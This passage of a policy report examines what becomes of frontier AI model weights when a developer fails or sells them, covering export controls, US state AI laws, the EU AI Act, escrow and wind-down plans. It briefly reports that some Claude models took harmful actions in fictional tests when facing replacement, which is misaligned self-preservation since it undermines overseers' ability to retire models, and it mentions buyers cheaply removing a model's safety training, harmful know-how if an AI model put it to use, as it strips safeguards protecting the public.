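| Foreign investor buys a few non-voting shares | Usually none | No licence | No licence without access to the model |
| Developer publishes the weights | None | No licence | Unclear |

Under the January 2025 rule, a failing developer could not have sold its most advanced model to a Brazilian company without a licence, but it apparently could have published the same weights for everyone, including that company. The rule was based on the assumption that developers would rarely give away such valuable models, which makes less sense for a company with no buyers and a few weeks of cash.

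An order like the one in June could also disrupt a sale between American companies. A trustee would have to keep foreign engineers away from the files, even those who maintained them, and an American buyer with foreign staff would have to do the same. The original letter was addressed to Anthropic, so BIS would probably need to send the buyer its own letter. Bidders cannot easily predict such orders, so some would lower their offers.

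As of early December 2026, weights had no export classification of their own, though the government could still use other powers to restrict a particular sale. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips outside China. It applies when a data centre provides them with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the government's measure of chip capacity), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company training large models would exceed this, but a buyer running one second-hand model for its own use could stay far below it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS may lack authority for parts of the rule, because a bill to give it power over remote access had not become law.

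### Whether the highest bidder is likely to be careless

People who worry about failing developers often reason that a company short of money will sell to the highest bidder, that its model could do serious harm, and that nobody will check whether the buyer can keep the model safe. If all three claims are true, a developer's financial trouble could leave a careless buyer with a dangerous model.

Price usually decides which buyer wins. A123 was sold to the highest bidder despite opposition in Congress, and a judge has limited room to prefer a safer buyer who would pay creditors less. The FTX sale was an exception that depended on a solvent company having a say over who its shareholders were.

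A high bidder may also protect the weights well, since a large company can often afford both the model and the security. But large AI developers have little use for another company's weights. Microsoft said it did not need a second chatbot when it made its deal with Inflection, and Disney left Character.AI's finished models out of its licence. The companies most interested in a second-hand model may be those that could not build a comparable one, and they are less likely to have experience protecting weights.

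Security costs can also favour a careless bidder. Suppose two companies each expect to earn $20 million from a model over three years, before security costs. One would spend $2 million a year on guarding it, so it can sensibly offer at most $14 million. The other plans to spend nothing on security and can offer up to $20 million. The careful buyer could beat that offer only if it expected to earn over $6 million more from the model than its rival did.

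### Whether anyone checks the buyer

Reviews of a bankruptcy sale usually examine the bidder's finances and the sale's effect on competition. CFIUS is the main body that might ask how a buyer would protect the weights, but it has no jurisdiction over an American buyer.

The controls therefore depend mainly on the buyer's nationality. A well-run British AI company could wait three months for permission to buy an American developer, while an American company with no security staff could complete the same purchase in weeks. This may be sensible if the main fear is that a foreign government will obtain the model, but it does much less to prevent that government from stealing the weights from a careless American owner.

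A sale may not make matters worse, though the argument also tends to assume that it does. TuSimple shared confidential information while its original leaders were still in charge. A developer that has laid off its engineers may protect its weights less well than almost any bidder would, so delaying a sale to examine the buyer could leave the weights less secure during the delay. A court could reduce this problem by requiring the company to keep the files encrypted and offline until the sale closes.

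### Whether the model is capable enough to matter

In the cases so far, none of the developers that failed or lost much of their staff had a model clearly ahead of every competitor's. This is partly because a company with an outstanding model can usually raise money or find a buyer before it runs out of cash, so the most capable models are less likely than ordinary ones to reach a bankruptcy auction.

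A leading developer could still fail suddenly, for example after a huge legal judgment or a long ban on its main product. Its weights could then pass to a buyer who removes the safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use. A buyer who ran Fable 5's weights without Anthropic's separate classifiers, and managed to train away the model's caution, would have something much closer to Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it considered the model better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

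The usual reply is that open models will soon do the same things. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which Dawn describes as nearly matching the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks. The January 2025 export rule partly reflected this reasoning by exempting closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model.

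Anthropic's response to the June order gives the reply some support. The company tested several other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from Moonshot. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not unusually dangerous. But if its results are right, keeping Fable 5's weights from a foreign buyer would not have kept this ability from anyone.

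For most failed developers, the reply is convincing, since their models are usually modified versions of open ones or old enough that open models have overtaken them. Even a new model would lose much of its lead during a sale. If open models trail by three months and a sale takes eight weeks, a model that was new on the day of the filing gives its buyer a lead of about five weeks. A full CFIUS investigation could delay the sale long enough to eliminate that lead.

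But an average lag can hide much larger differences in particular skills. Anthropic's test covered routine vulnerabilities, and the company says the reported technique did not unlock the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual. An open model might match Mythos 5 on general benchmarks and still be far worse at breaking into a well-defended network. A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs to find a weakness only once before the software's owner fixes it.

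Some models may never have a close public equivalent. A developer might train a model on private laboratory results or years of confidential records from industrial control systems, and nobody could reproduce it without that data. Public models could also fall further behind if governments or companies stop releasing their best models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if officials consider models at the level of Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either.

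When a developer publishes a capable model, security teams can study it and use it to find weaknesses in their own software. But if a single buyer gets the weights in a confidential sale, they may not know that anyone outside the original company has them.

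## What AI laws require when a model is sold or its developer closes

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act do not require a regulator's approval before a developer sells its weights. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The three state laws place their duties on the company that trained the model, so after a sale there may be nobody who has to meet them. A confidential sale would be less worrying if someone had to tell a regulator about it, or if the buyer took over the seller's safety duties.

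### Which companies the state laws cover

The state laws share most of their wording. Each covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes later modifications as well as the original training run (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). A frontier developer is a company that trained such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies under common control, such as a parent) had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

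This is the same computing threshold as in the January 2025 export rule, and BIS thought no model had yet met it. The state laws therefore probably would not have covered Inflection's models at the time of the Microsoft deal, and nothing suggests that they cover Character.AI's. The laws matter in the rarer case where a leading developer collapses.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. The report can be very basic, covering matters such as the model's languages and intended uses. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material chance that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

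Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. They must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

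### Whether the duties follow the weights

The final text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. A company that buys finished weights has done neither, so it can run the model, sell access to it and resell the weights without becoming a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

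The gap is smaller if the buyer already trains leading models. Google, for example, would be a large frontier developer because of the models it trains itself, and its framework would presumably have to cover a model it bought. But the more likely buyers could not have trained the model themselves, and the definition leaves them out.

The rules are less clear for a buyer that trains the model further. California and New York count only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A buyer that does only a little fine-tuning is probably not covered, because it has used very little computing power itself, even though the model's total is above 10^26. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) omits those words and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the required computing power.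 Illinois could argue that fine-tuning is training and that the original run counts towards the total.

A developer that sells a model it has never released may have to publish a release report first. All three laws define deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, and a sale of weights seems to fit that definition. The laws make an exception when the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That would cover a bidder testing the model before an auction, and perhaps a buyer that plans to finish training it. The sale requires no new report if the model is already on the market and the seller has not substantially changed it.

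New York and Illinois also require a filing that could reveal a sale. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in either state. If the developer is private, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, requires renewal every two years or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", whichever comes first. Illinois requires annual renewal and uses the same wording about transfers.

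Regulators may learn of a sale this way, though probably not before it happens. A seller that has just sold its only frontier model may not renew its statement because it no longer needs one, and a small buyer does not have to file one. The ownership list would have shown who was behind Character.AI's buyer, which the states had asked, but a newly formed company would not have to file it because it would not be a large frontier developer.

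Both laws allow a penalty of $1,000 a day if "any person" operates a "large frontier model" in the state without the filing that the section requires, and a regulator might use this wording against a small buyer. The buyer could answer that the section requires a filing only from large frontier developers. Neither law defines a "large frontier model", so the wording may just be loose drafting. Even if the regulator won, the daily penalty would come to $365,000 a year, and the buyer would have to submit a form about its ownership but not write a safety framework.

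### The passage New York removed

New York's legislators had originally written a rule for transferred models. In S. 6953-A, an early version of the bill published by the New York State Senate, the rule applied when a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself. The recipient "shall be considered the large developer" and would take on all the law's duties. The rule was still in the bill that went to the governor in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

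The final law omits the sentence on transfers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. S. 8828 repealed the whole earlier article and replaced it with a new one. None of the ten sections of the codified law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), covers who becomes responsible after a sale. The final research exemption for universities also has no condition about later transferring intellectual property to a company, although National Law Review writes that universities lose the exemption if they do so.

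The amendment brought the wording of New York's law close to California's. The passage may have disappeared with the rest of the old text, not because anyone objected to it.

The passage would not have covered every deal. Inflection licensed its technology to Microsoft but kept ownership, so Microsoft would not have taken over Inflection's duties. A seller about to close could also have kept some minor right in the model, and the duties would have stayed with the seller. Because copyright may not cover weights, a buyer might have argued that it had received no intellectual property rights. But in an ordinary bankruptcy sale of everything the developer owned, the passage would have made the buyer responsible, regardless of the buyer's size.

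### What happens when the developer's revenue falls

S. 6953-A also defined a large developer differently, as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one of them. Past spending cannot go down, so a developer that met this test would have kept its duties as its business shrank. Hochul had this test replaced with the $500 million revenue test to match California, according to National Law Review.

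The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a fall in revenue affects a developer's status only after a delay. A developer with revenue of $600 million in 2027 and $300 million in 2028 remains a large frontier developer until the end of 2028. From 1 January 2029, it no longer has to maintain a safety framework or follow the framework's provisions on protecting weights, although it still has the same models.

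The delay is useful if a company collapses quickly. But in a slow decline, the strictest duties can end while the company still holds the weights, perhaps after it has laid off its security staff. A well-funded developer with a free product, such as Inflection in 2023, may never reach the threshold.

Who has these duties also depends on how the sale is structured. If a large company buys the developer's shares, the developer is still the company that trained the model, and its new parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million. If the large company buys only the weights, the duties stay with the seller. A buyer that chooses an asset purchase to avoid the seller's lawsuits may therefore avoid these duties too.

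A smaller frontier developer keeps the basic duties, but the laws provide few ways to enforce them. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large developers, and none of the three laws sets a fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a release report or conceals an incident. A state might try to use a more general consumer protection law.

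California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at frontier developers of every size, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A failing company cannot use a severance agreement to stop these employees from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who sees a colleague copying the weights would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law. New York's final act has no equivalent section.

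### What happens when the developer closes

No state law requires a developer to warn the state that it is closing, to erase or secure its weights, or to name someone who will be responsible for the model afterwards. A bankruptcy filing does not end a developer's existing duties, and states can still enforce safety laws against a bankrupt company. But the duties apply to a particular company, and once it dissolves, nobody is left to perform them.

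Because Illinois's law uses the present tense, a developer that has permanently stopped training could argue even earlier that it is no longer a person who "trains" a frontier model. A court would probably reject this argument, because the same reading would exempt a healthy developer between training runs.

The reporting rules are also weak on theft. Under all three laws, unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a liquidator discovers that someone has copied the files but nobody is hurt, the laws do not require a report of the theft alone. S. 6953-A would have required a report within 72 hours of a theft or "inadvertent release" of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final New York and Illinois laws keep the 72-hour deadline but apply it to the narrower definition, and California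 allows 15 days.

Records can disappear in the same way. A developer that removes sensitive details from a document it has to publish must keep them for five years. Illinois requires a large developer to keep its full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If a buyer keeps offering the model, that period could run for a decade after the developer closes, but the law does not assign the report to anyone else.

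### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has a narrow rule about bankruptcy. Article 18 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These include the technical documentation, quality management records and the declaration that the system meets EU rules. If the provider "goes bankrupt or ceases its activity" before the ten years are over, the member state where it is established must have rules for keeping the documents available to the authorities.

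High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or marks exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk, and neither is a general-purpose model by itself. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in early December 2026. Once they do, Article 18 will preserve the paperwork, so an inspector could find out how a failed company tested its recruitment software. It does not require anyone to guard or delete the weights.

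Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider and takes over responsibility for it. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, which a company in liquidation may not be able to do.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Their providers must document how they built each model and publish a summary of its training data. If a provider used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the American figure, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty protects weights more directly than any duty in the state laws, and it has no revenue threshold. A provider from outside the EU must also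 appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The Act has no equivalent of Article 25 for general-purpose models. It defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that buys a finished model and leaves it unchanged does not clearly meet this definition. The European Commission could argue that a buyer of all the rights takes on the seller's duties, since they would otherwise lapse. The buyer could reply that EU legislators chose not to write a rule for models like the one they wrote for rebranded high-risk systems.

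The position is clearer if the buyer modifies the model. In guidelines issued in July 2025, which do not bind the courts, the Commission said that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then relate to the modification. If the buyer cannot estimate the original figure, perhaps because the training records were lost in the bankruptcy, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

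### One sale under four laws

Suppose Pellwick, an American developer, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Its revenue was $600 million in 2027. In 2028 it loses its largest customers and files for bankruptcy. In October the court approves a sale of the weights to Dunmore, an American company with annual revenue of $50 million and no wealthy affiliates. Dunmore has never trained a frontier model. It offers Pellwick's model, unchanged, to the same customers, and Pellwick closes.

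| Law | Pellwick's duties before the sale | Dunmore's duties after the sale | What nobody has to do after Pellwick closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk, report incidents | None | Follow a framework or report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Probably none | The same, and probably file a statement |
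| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, plus an annual audit | Probably none | The same as New York, and commission audits or keep old audit reports |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Uncertain | Possibly all of Pellwick's duties, except that its EU representative keeps the technical documents |

Dunmore would not break any of the state AI laws by storing the weights on a poorly protected server. It would still face ordinary liability if its carelessness injured someone, and export controls could limit who else may receive them. The EU would have to show that Dunmore was a provider before enforcing the duty to secure the model. If Pellwick also sold recruitment software built on the model, Article 18 would apply to that software's documents. Because Pellwick is not established in the EU, the relevant national rules would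 be those of the country where its representative is based.

If the sale slips from October 2028 to January 2029 and Pellwick's 2028 revenue was only $300 million, Pellwick stops being a large frontier developer before the buyer receives the weights. State law then no longer requires it to follow a framework in the last weeks of the case, when it may have the fewest people watching its servers. The EU duties continue because they do not depend on revenue.

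If Dunmore instead bought Pellwick's shares, Pellwick would remain the frontier developer under the state laws and the provider in the EU. From 2029 the two companies' combined revenue of $350 million would still be too low for the strictest state duties, but Pellwick would have to report critical safety incidents.

Dunmore could also buy the weights and train the model further. It would need more than 10^26 operations to exceed the Commission's one-third threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so this would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million, nearly three times Dunmore's annual revenue. Removing a model's safety training costs a tiny fraction of that, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 showed, so Dunmore could make the model much more dangerous without coming near the threshold. If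 Dunmore had no way to estimate Pellwick's computing power, the substitute threshold would be 30 times lower, and Dunmore could reach it for under $5 million.

### The case for revenue thresholds

California's legislators wanted to regulate the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Preparing a safety framework, regular risk summaries and an audit takes up a much larger share of staff time at a company with 40 employees than at Google. Revenue is also easier for outsiders to check than computing costs, because it appears in a company's accounts. New York's earlier test would have relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate of what its training runs cost.

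There is also a case for relief from these laws in bankruptcy. A fine on an insolvent developer mostly takes money from its creditors, and that money might do more good if the company spent it on security. If every buyer had to accept all the duties, a hospital or university that wanted a model for its own use might not bid. The trustee could then be left with a model it couldn't sell and no money to store it safely.

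These arguments are strongest for a start-up training its first models, and much weaker for a buyer like Dunmore. Dunmore's model is as close to the frontier as it was the day before the sale, when Pellwick had to follow a safety framework for it. The danger from stolen weights does not depend on how much their owner earned last year. California's legislators partly recognised this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need further laws. But that finding is about small companies that develop models and does not mention those that buy them.

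Officials already have some power to revisit these rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could suggest including buyers, though only the legislature can change the law. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can adopt additional reporting requirements, and might use them to make large developers give notice before selling a model. It probably could not classify a small buyer as a frontier developer, because the statute defines that term.

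## Promises and proposals for an orderly closure

None of these laws requires a developer to plan for its closure. Much therefore depends on what the developer promises or arranges while it still has money.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of any future model it used heavily inside the company. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives reasons that concern the effects of retiring models and have little to do with bankruptcy. In fictional tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hoped that gentler retirement practices would make this less likely. It also considered users who prefer an older model and researchers who compare models over time. Its most speculative reason was that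 models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic described the promise as a small, low-cost step. At a common archive storage price of about $1 per terabyte a month, a file as large as Kimi K3's would cost less than $20 a year to keep. Offering every old model to the public would cost much more, because that expense grows roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes this as the company's first full retirement under the new process, which includes an interview with the model. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other developers.

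The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists. Anthropic later added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete the weights, in the document it uses to shape Claude's character. It also said there that it would try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceased to exist, but it did not name a custodian or describe a fund.

A company in Chapter 11 still exists, so the promise to preserve models would not end on the day of the filing. The promise does not rule out a sale, since a buyer's copy would also preserve the model. It is a public statement and not a contract, so users probably could not enforce it against a trustee who wanted to stop paying for storage. Preservation can also make a closure more dangerous, because a developer that has kept every model has more files to guard when it runs out of money.

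### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It would work out the details case by case, but the promise would typically take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

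OpenAI's Charter does not mention insolvency. Its promise to help a rival depends on the rival's progress, so OpenAI could run out of money without having to help anyone. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise presents the promise as a way to avoid a race late in the development of AGI.

Both things could happen at once, since investors may leave a company whose rival is about to succeed. OpenAI could then license its models to the rival and let its staff move there, much as Inflection did with Microsoft. But it would need to charge a fair price, because creditors could challenge a gift from an insolvent company. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, but a bankruptcy trustee would answer mainly to creditors.

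It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in April but did not repeat the promise. He expected that OpenAI would at times work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But Altman did not expressly withdraw the promise, and he wrote that OpenAI would be open about changes to its principles.

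### What safety frameworks cover

Developers' safety frameworks mainly address danger from the models, not the developer running out of money. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. METR does not list the sale or closure of the company among the common elements, although an individual framework could still cover it.

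A halt could itself lead to closure, because a developer that withdraws its main product loses the income that pays its security staff. The online discussion *A frontier AI company should shut down* includes a suggestion that developers protect their option to close before they sell shares to the public. Shareholders might otherwise sue a company that closed because its models looked too dangerous.

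### Comparing the arrangements

Escrow, wind-down plans and public custody would go further than these promises. Each needs someone to pay for it and someone to control the weights, and each has to hold up in bankruptcy court.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the keys | Does it bind a bankruptcy court? | Whom does it protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preservation promise | Anthropic | Anthropic, then any trustee | No | Mainly users and researchers |
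| OpenAI's Charter clause | OpenAI | OpenAI, perhaps with the project it helps | No | The public, if the other project is careful |
| Escrow | Often the customer | The escrow agent, then the customer | Partly, if the contract uses suitable triggers | Customers |
| Wind-down plan | The developer, in advance | A custodian, with others | Mostly not, but money held in trust may be safe | The public, and customers if the fund is large enough |
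| Public custody | Taxpayers | A public body | Yes, if a statute provides for it | The public, and customers if the service continues |

### How escrow works

In an escrow arrangement, the developer deposits its technology with an agent, who releases it to the customer if a stated event occurs. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, a guide from a company that sells the service, recommends depositing models, fine-tuning data and other parts of the system. In *AI escrow*, the company offers to update the deposit daily and check it monthly, and gives insolvency, discontinued support and material breach as examples of events that trigger release. SCL's *Software Escrow* lists similar events for ordinary software.

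A customer should ask the agent to run the model using only the deposited files. Otherwise, the customer might discover after the developer has closed that the deposit lacks the tokenizer, the component that converts text into numbers for the model.

The developer can deposit only what it has a right to share, so a company that fine-tuned someone else's closed model would normally need the owner's permission. If the company only uses a model over the internet, its customers would receive prompts and workflows, which they could try to use with another model.

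### Why insolvency is an unreliable trigger

Section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code makes most clauses triggered by insolvency unenforceable after a filing, which weakens the release trigger that customers are likely to think of first. An agent who released the weights solely because the developer was bankrupt might be acting on an invalid clause, and might also violate the automatic halt on creditors' actions if the deposited copy belonged to the estate. A cautious agent would wait for the judge's permission, and the customer might have no working service in the meantime.

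The exception for non-assignable contracts mainly helps a licensor whose licensee has failed, so it would rarely help an escrow customer whose supplier has failed.

A customer can reduce the problem by choosing release triggers based on the developer's performance. Suppose the contract allows release after the service has been offline for ten days. If the developer switches off its servers and files for bankruptcy in the same week, the customer can rely on the outage, which would have triggered release even if the developer were solvent. The contract should also license the model from the start and delay only delivery of the file. The customer could then use section 365(n) to protect an existing right to collect the file from the agent.

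Section 365(e) does not apply before a bankruptcy filing, so an early release is safer. Insolvency triggers are also more dependable in England, where the comparable statutory ban stops suppliers from terminating contracts because a company has become insolvent but does not cover the company's customers.

### Whether customers could use the weights

A customer may receive the weights and still be unable to run the model. Kimi K3's file would fit in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which would cost about $350,000 a year to rent at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. The customer would also need engineers to operate the model, install security updates and replace any missing safety filters. Morgan Lewis notes that AI assets may depend on other companies' infrastructure and service commitments, which an escrow agent cannot deliver. A large hospital group might manage all this, but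 a school that rents a chatbot tutor probably could not.

Escrow can also increase the risk to the public. If a developer with 40 customers fails and the agent releases the model to all of them, there are 40 more copies to protect. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write contracts that let them restrict a model in extraordinary circumstances, but restricting it becomes almost impossible once customers have the weights. An agent could run one copy for all the customers, but someone would have to pay for the chips and staff.

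Many customers would do better to prepare for a switch to another model. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026) recommends that they secure rights to the prompts, test data and other material they created. It also suggests requiring the supplier to help a replacement supplier and to certify in writing that it and its subcontractors have deleted the customer's data. A bankrupt supplier could reject the contract, so customers should keep their own copies of anything they need.

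### How banks plan for failure

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress required the largest US banks to write resolution plans, also known as living wills. Each bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. It identifies its most important operations, the money and staff needed to keep them running, and the businesses it could sell.

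The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans. If both agencies decide that a plan is not credible and the bank does not fix it, they can make the bank hold more capital or limit its growth. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from buying non-bank businesses or setting up new foreign banking units because it had not fixed its plan. They lifted the limits the following year.

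Under the statute, a resolution plan does not bind a bankruptcy court. The plans are useful mainly because they make banks prepare, for example by holding debt that can absorb losses and signing contracts that keep essential services running during a bankruptcy. Officials may still choose another course, as in March 2023, when the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse instead of carrying out the resolution plan they had prepared.

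### What an AI wind-down plan would contain

No leading AI developer seems to have published a comparable plan. Such a plan could start with an independent custodian that keeps an encrypted copy of the weights offline. The developer could divide the key between itself, the custodian and a public security agency, so that any two of them could open the file together but no one could sell it alone. In a bankruptcy, the trustee would take over the developer's part of the key. The custodian and the agency could technically open the file without the trustee, but they would need the court's permission if the weights belonged to the estate.

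The custodian would also need good security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, although it found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Keeping the copy offline would reduce the risk of theft.

Guarding weights costs much less than running a service. Suppose the custodian needs four engineers at $25,000 a month each, plus $400,000 for audits, legal advice and equipment. Six months would cost $1 million, less than Character.AI lost in four days before it filed. The company would have lost at least $24 million by running its service for another three months. A small reserve could therefore pay to protect the public from a theft of the weights, but giving customers time to move elsewhere would require a much larger one.

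The developer would have to put this money out of its creditors' reach while it was still solvent, because cash in its own account would become part of the bankruptcy estate. Owners of US nuclear plants commonly save for decommissioning in trusts outside their control. An AI developer could do the same, or pay for a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the custodian. Waiting until after the filing to look for the money would be risky. Chafetz and colleagues warn that companies with fragmented or uncertain ownership of their AI assets may struggle to finance a Chapter 11 case.

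A plan could also save time by approving possible buyers before any crisis. The developer could set security tests and invite likely bidders to take them. A closed list of friendly competitors would be worse because it could lower the price and raise antitrust concerns. The judge could still accept a higher bid from an unapproved company, so the developer should ask its lenders to agree to the tests when they make their loans. A lender's promise to sell only to a buyer that has passed the tests would also cover a private sale after a default.

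The plan would also need a deletion procedure that lists every copy, names the people who must erase each one and provides for an independent witness. Barrett and colleagues suggest that large-scale users of computing set up a direct line to their cloud operators for emergency shutdowns. A custodian could use the same contacts to make sure that a host didn't keep a forgotten backup or erase the only good copy too soon. The procedure would work only for weights that nobody had released or leaked.

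Deletion also conflicts with other aims. Creditors may want to sell the model, courts may need it as evidence, and a developer may have promised to preserve it. A plan could set the sequence in advance: try to sell the weights to a qualified buyer for six months, then store them until any lawsuits end, and then either erase them or pass them to a permanent archive. Creditors could still ask the judge for a different arrangement.

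A developer could bind its creditors more firmly by having a separate company own the weights from the start and license them to the business that serves customers. If that business failed, its estate would contain the licence but not the weights. Lenders would probably charge more for a loan that did not give them a claim on the weights, and a judge might disregard the separation if the two companies had operated as one.

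### Public ownership and custody

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the public to take over the largest developers if they fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the two companies may never be profitable because their models lose value within months and competitors give similar ones away, though many people would still miss their products. Under the proposal, public laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Executives and investors would receive no golden parachute, and staff pay would follow civil service levels.

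Schneier and Sanders had earlier proposed an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would develop and operate their own models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders' AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026). Customers could switch to those models if a private developer closed, but the proposal would not secure the closed developer's weights.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would give the public half of the stock in leading AI companies. People's Policy Project (2026), which defends the idea, values the shares at over $1 trillion. As a shareholder, the public could influence a healthy developer, perhaps by insisting on a wind-down plan, but it would have much less power in a bankruptcy, where shareholders rank behind creditors.

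In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading developer, doubts that nationalisation would preserve what makes these companies valuable. He argues that a model the government took by force would fall behind its closed competitors within about three months, because the researchers who could improve it would be free to leave and the government cannot seize what they know. Civil service pay would give them more reason to leave. His example is a healthy company under government pressure, but a bankrupt developer may already have lost many of its researchers.

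This criticism applies much less to custody alone. A public body that only had to guard or erase weights would not need a research team, and it would not matter if the model became outdated. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a developer withholding a model like Mythos from general release has already conceded the main premise of state control. If the model is too dangerous for most customers, it is hard to defend letting creditors choose its next owner.

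However, the government might want the weights for its own purposes. According to jhallard, the US Department of War threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to change Anthropic's terms of service. The department later designated the company a supply chain risk. A public custodian would therefore need legal limits on running or altering a model. Otherwise, the government could use a bankruptcy to obtain what the developer had refused to provide.

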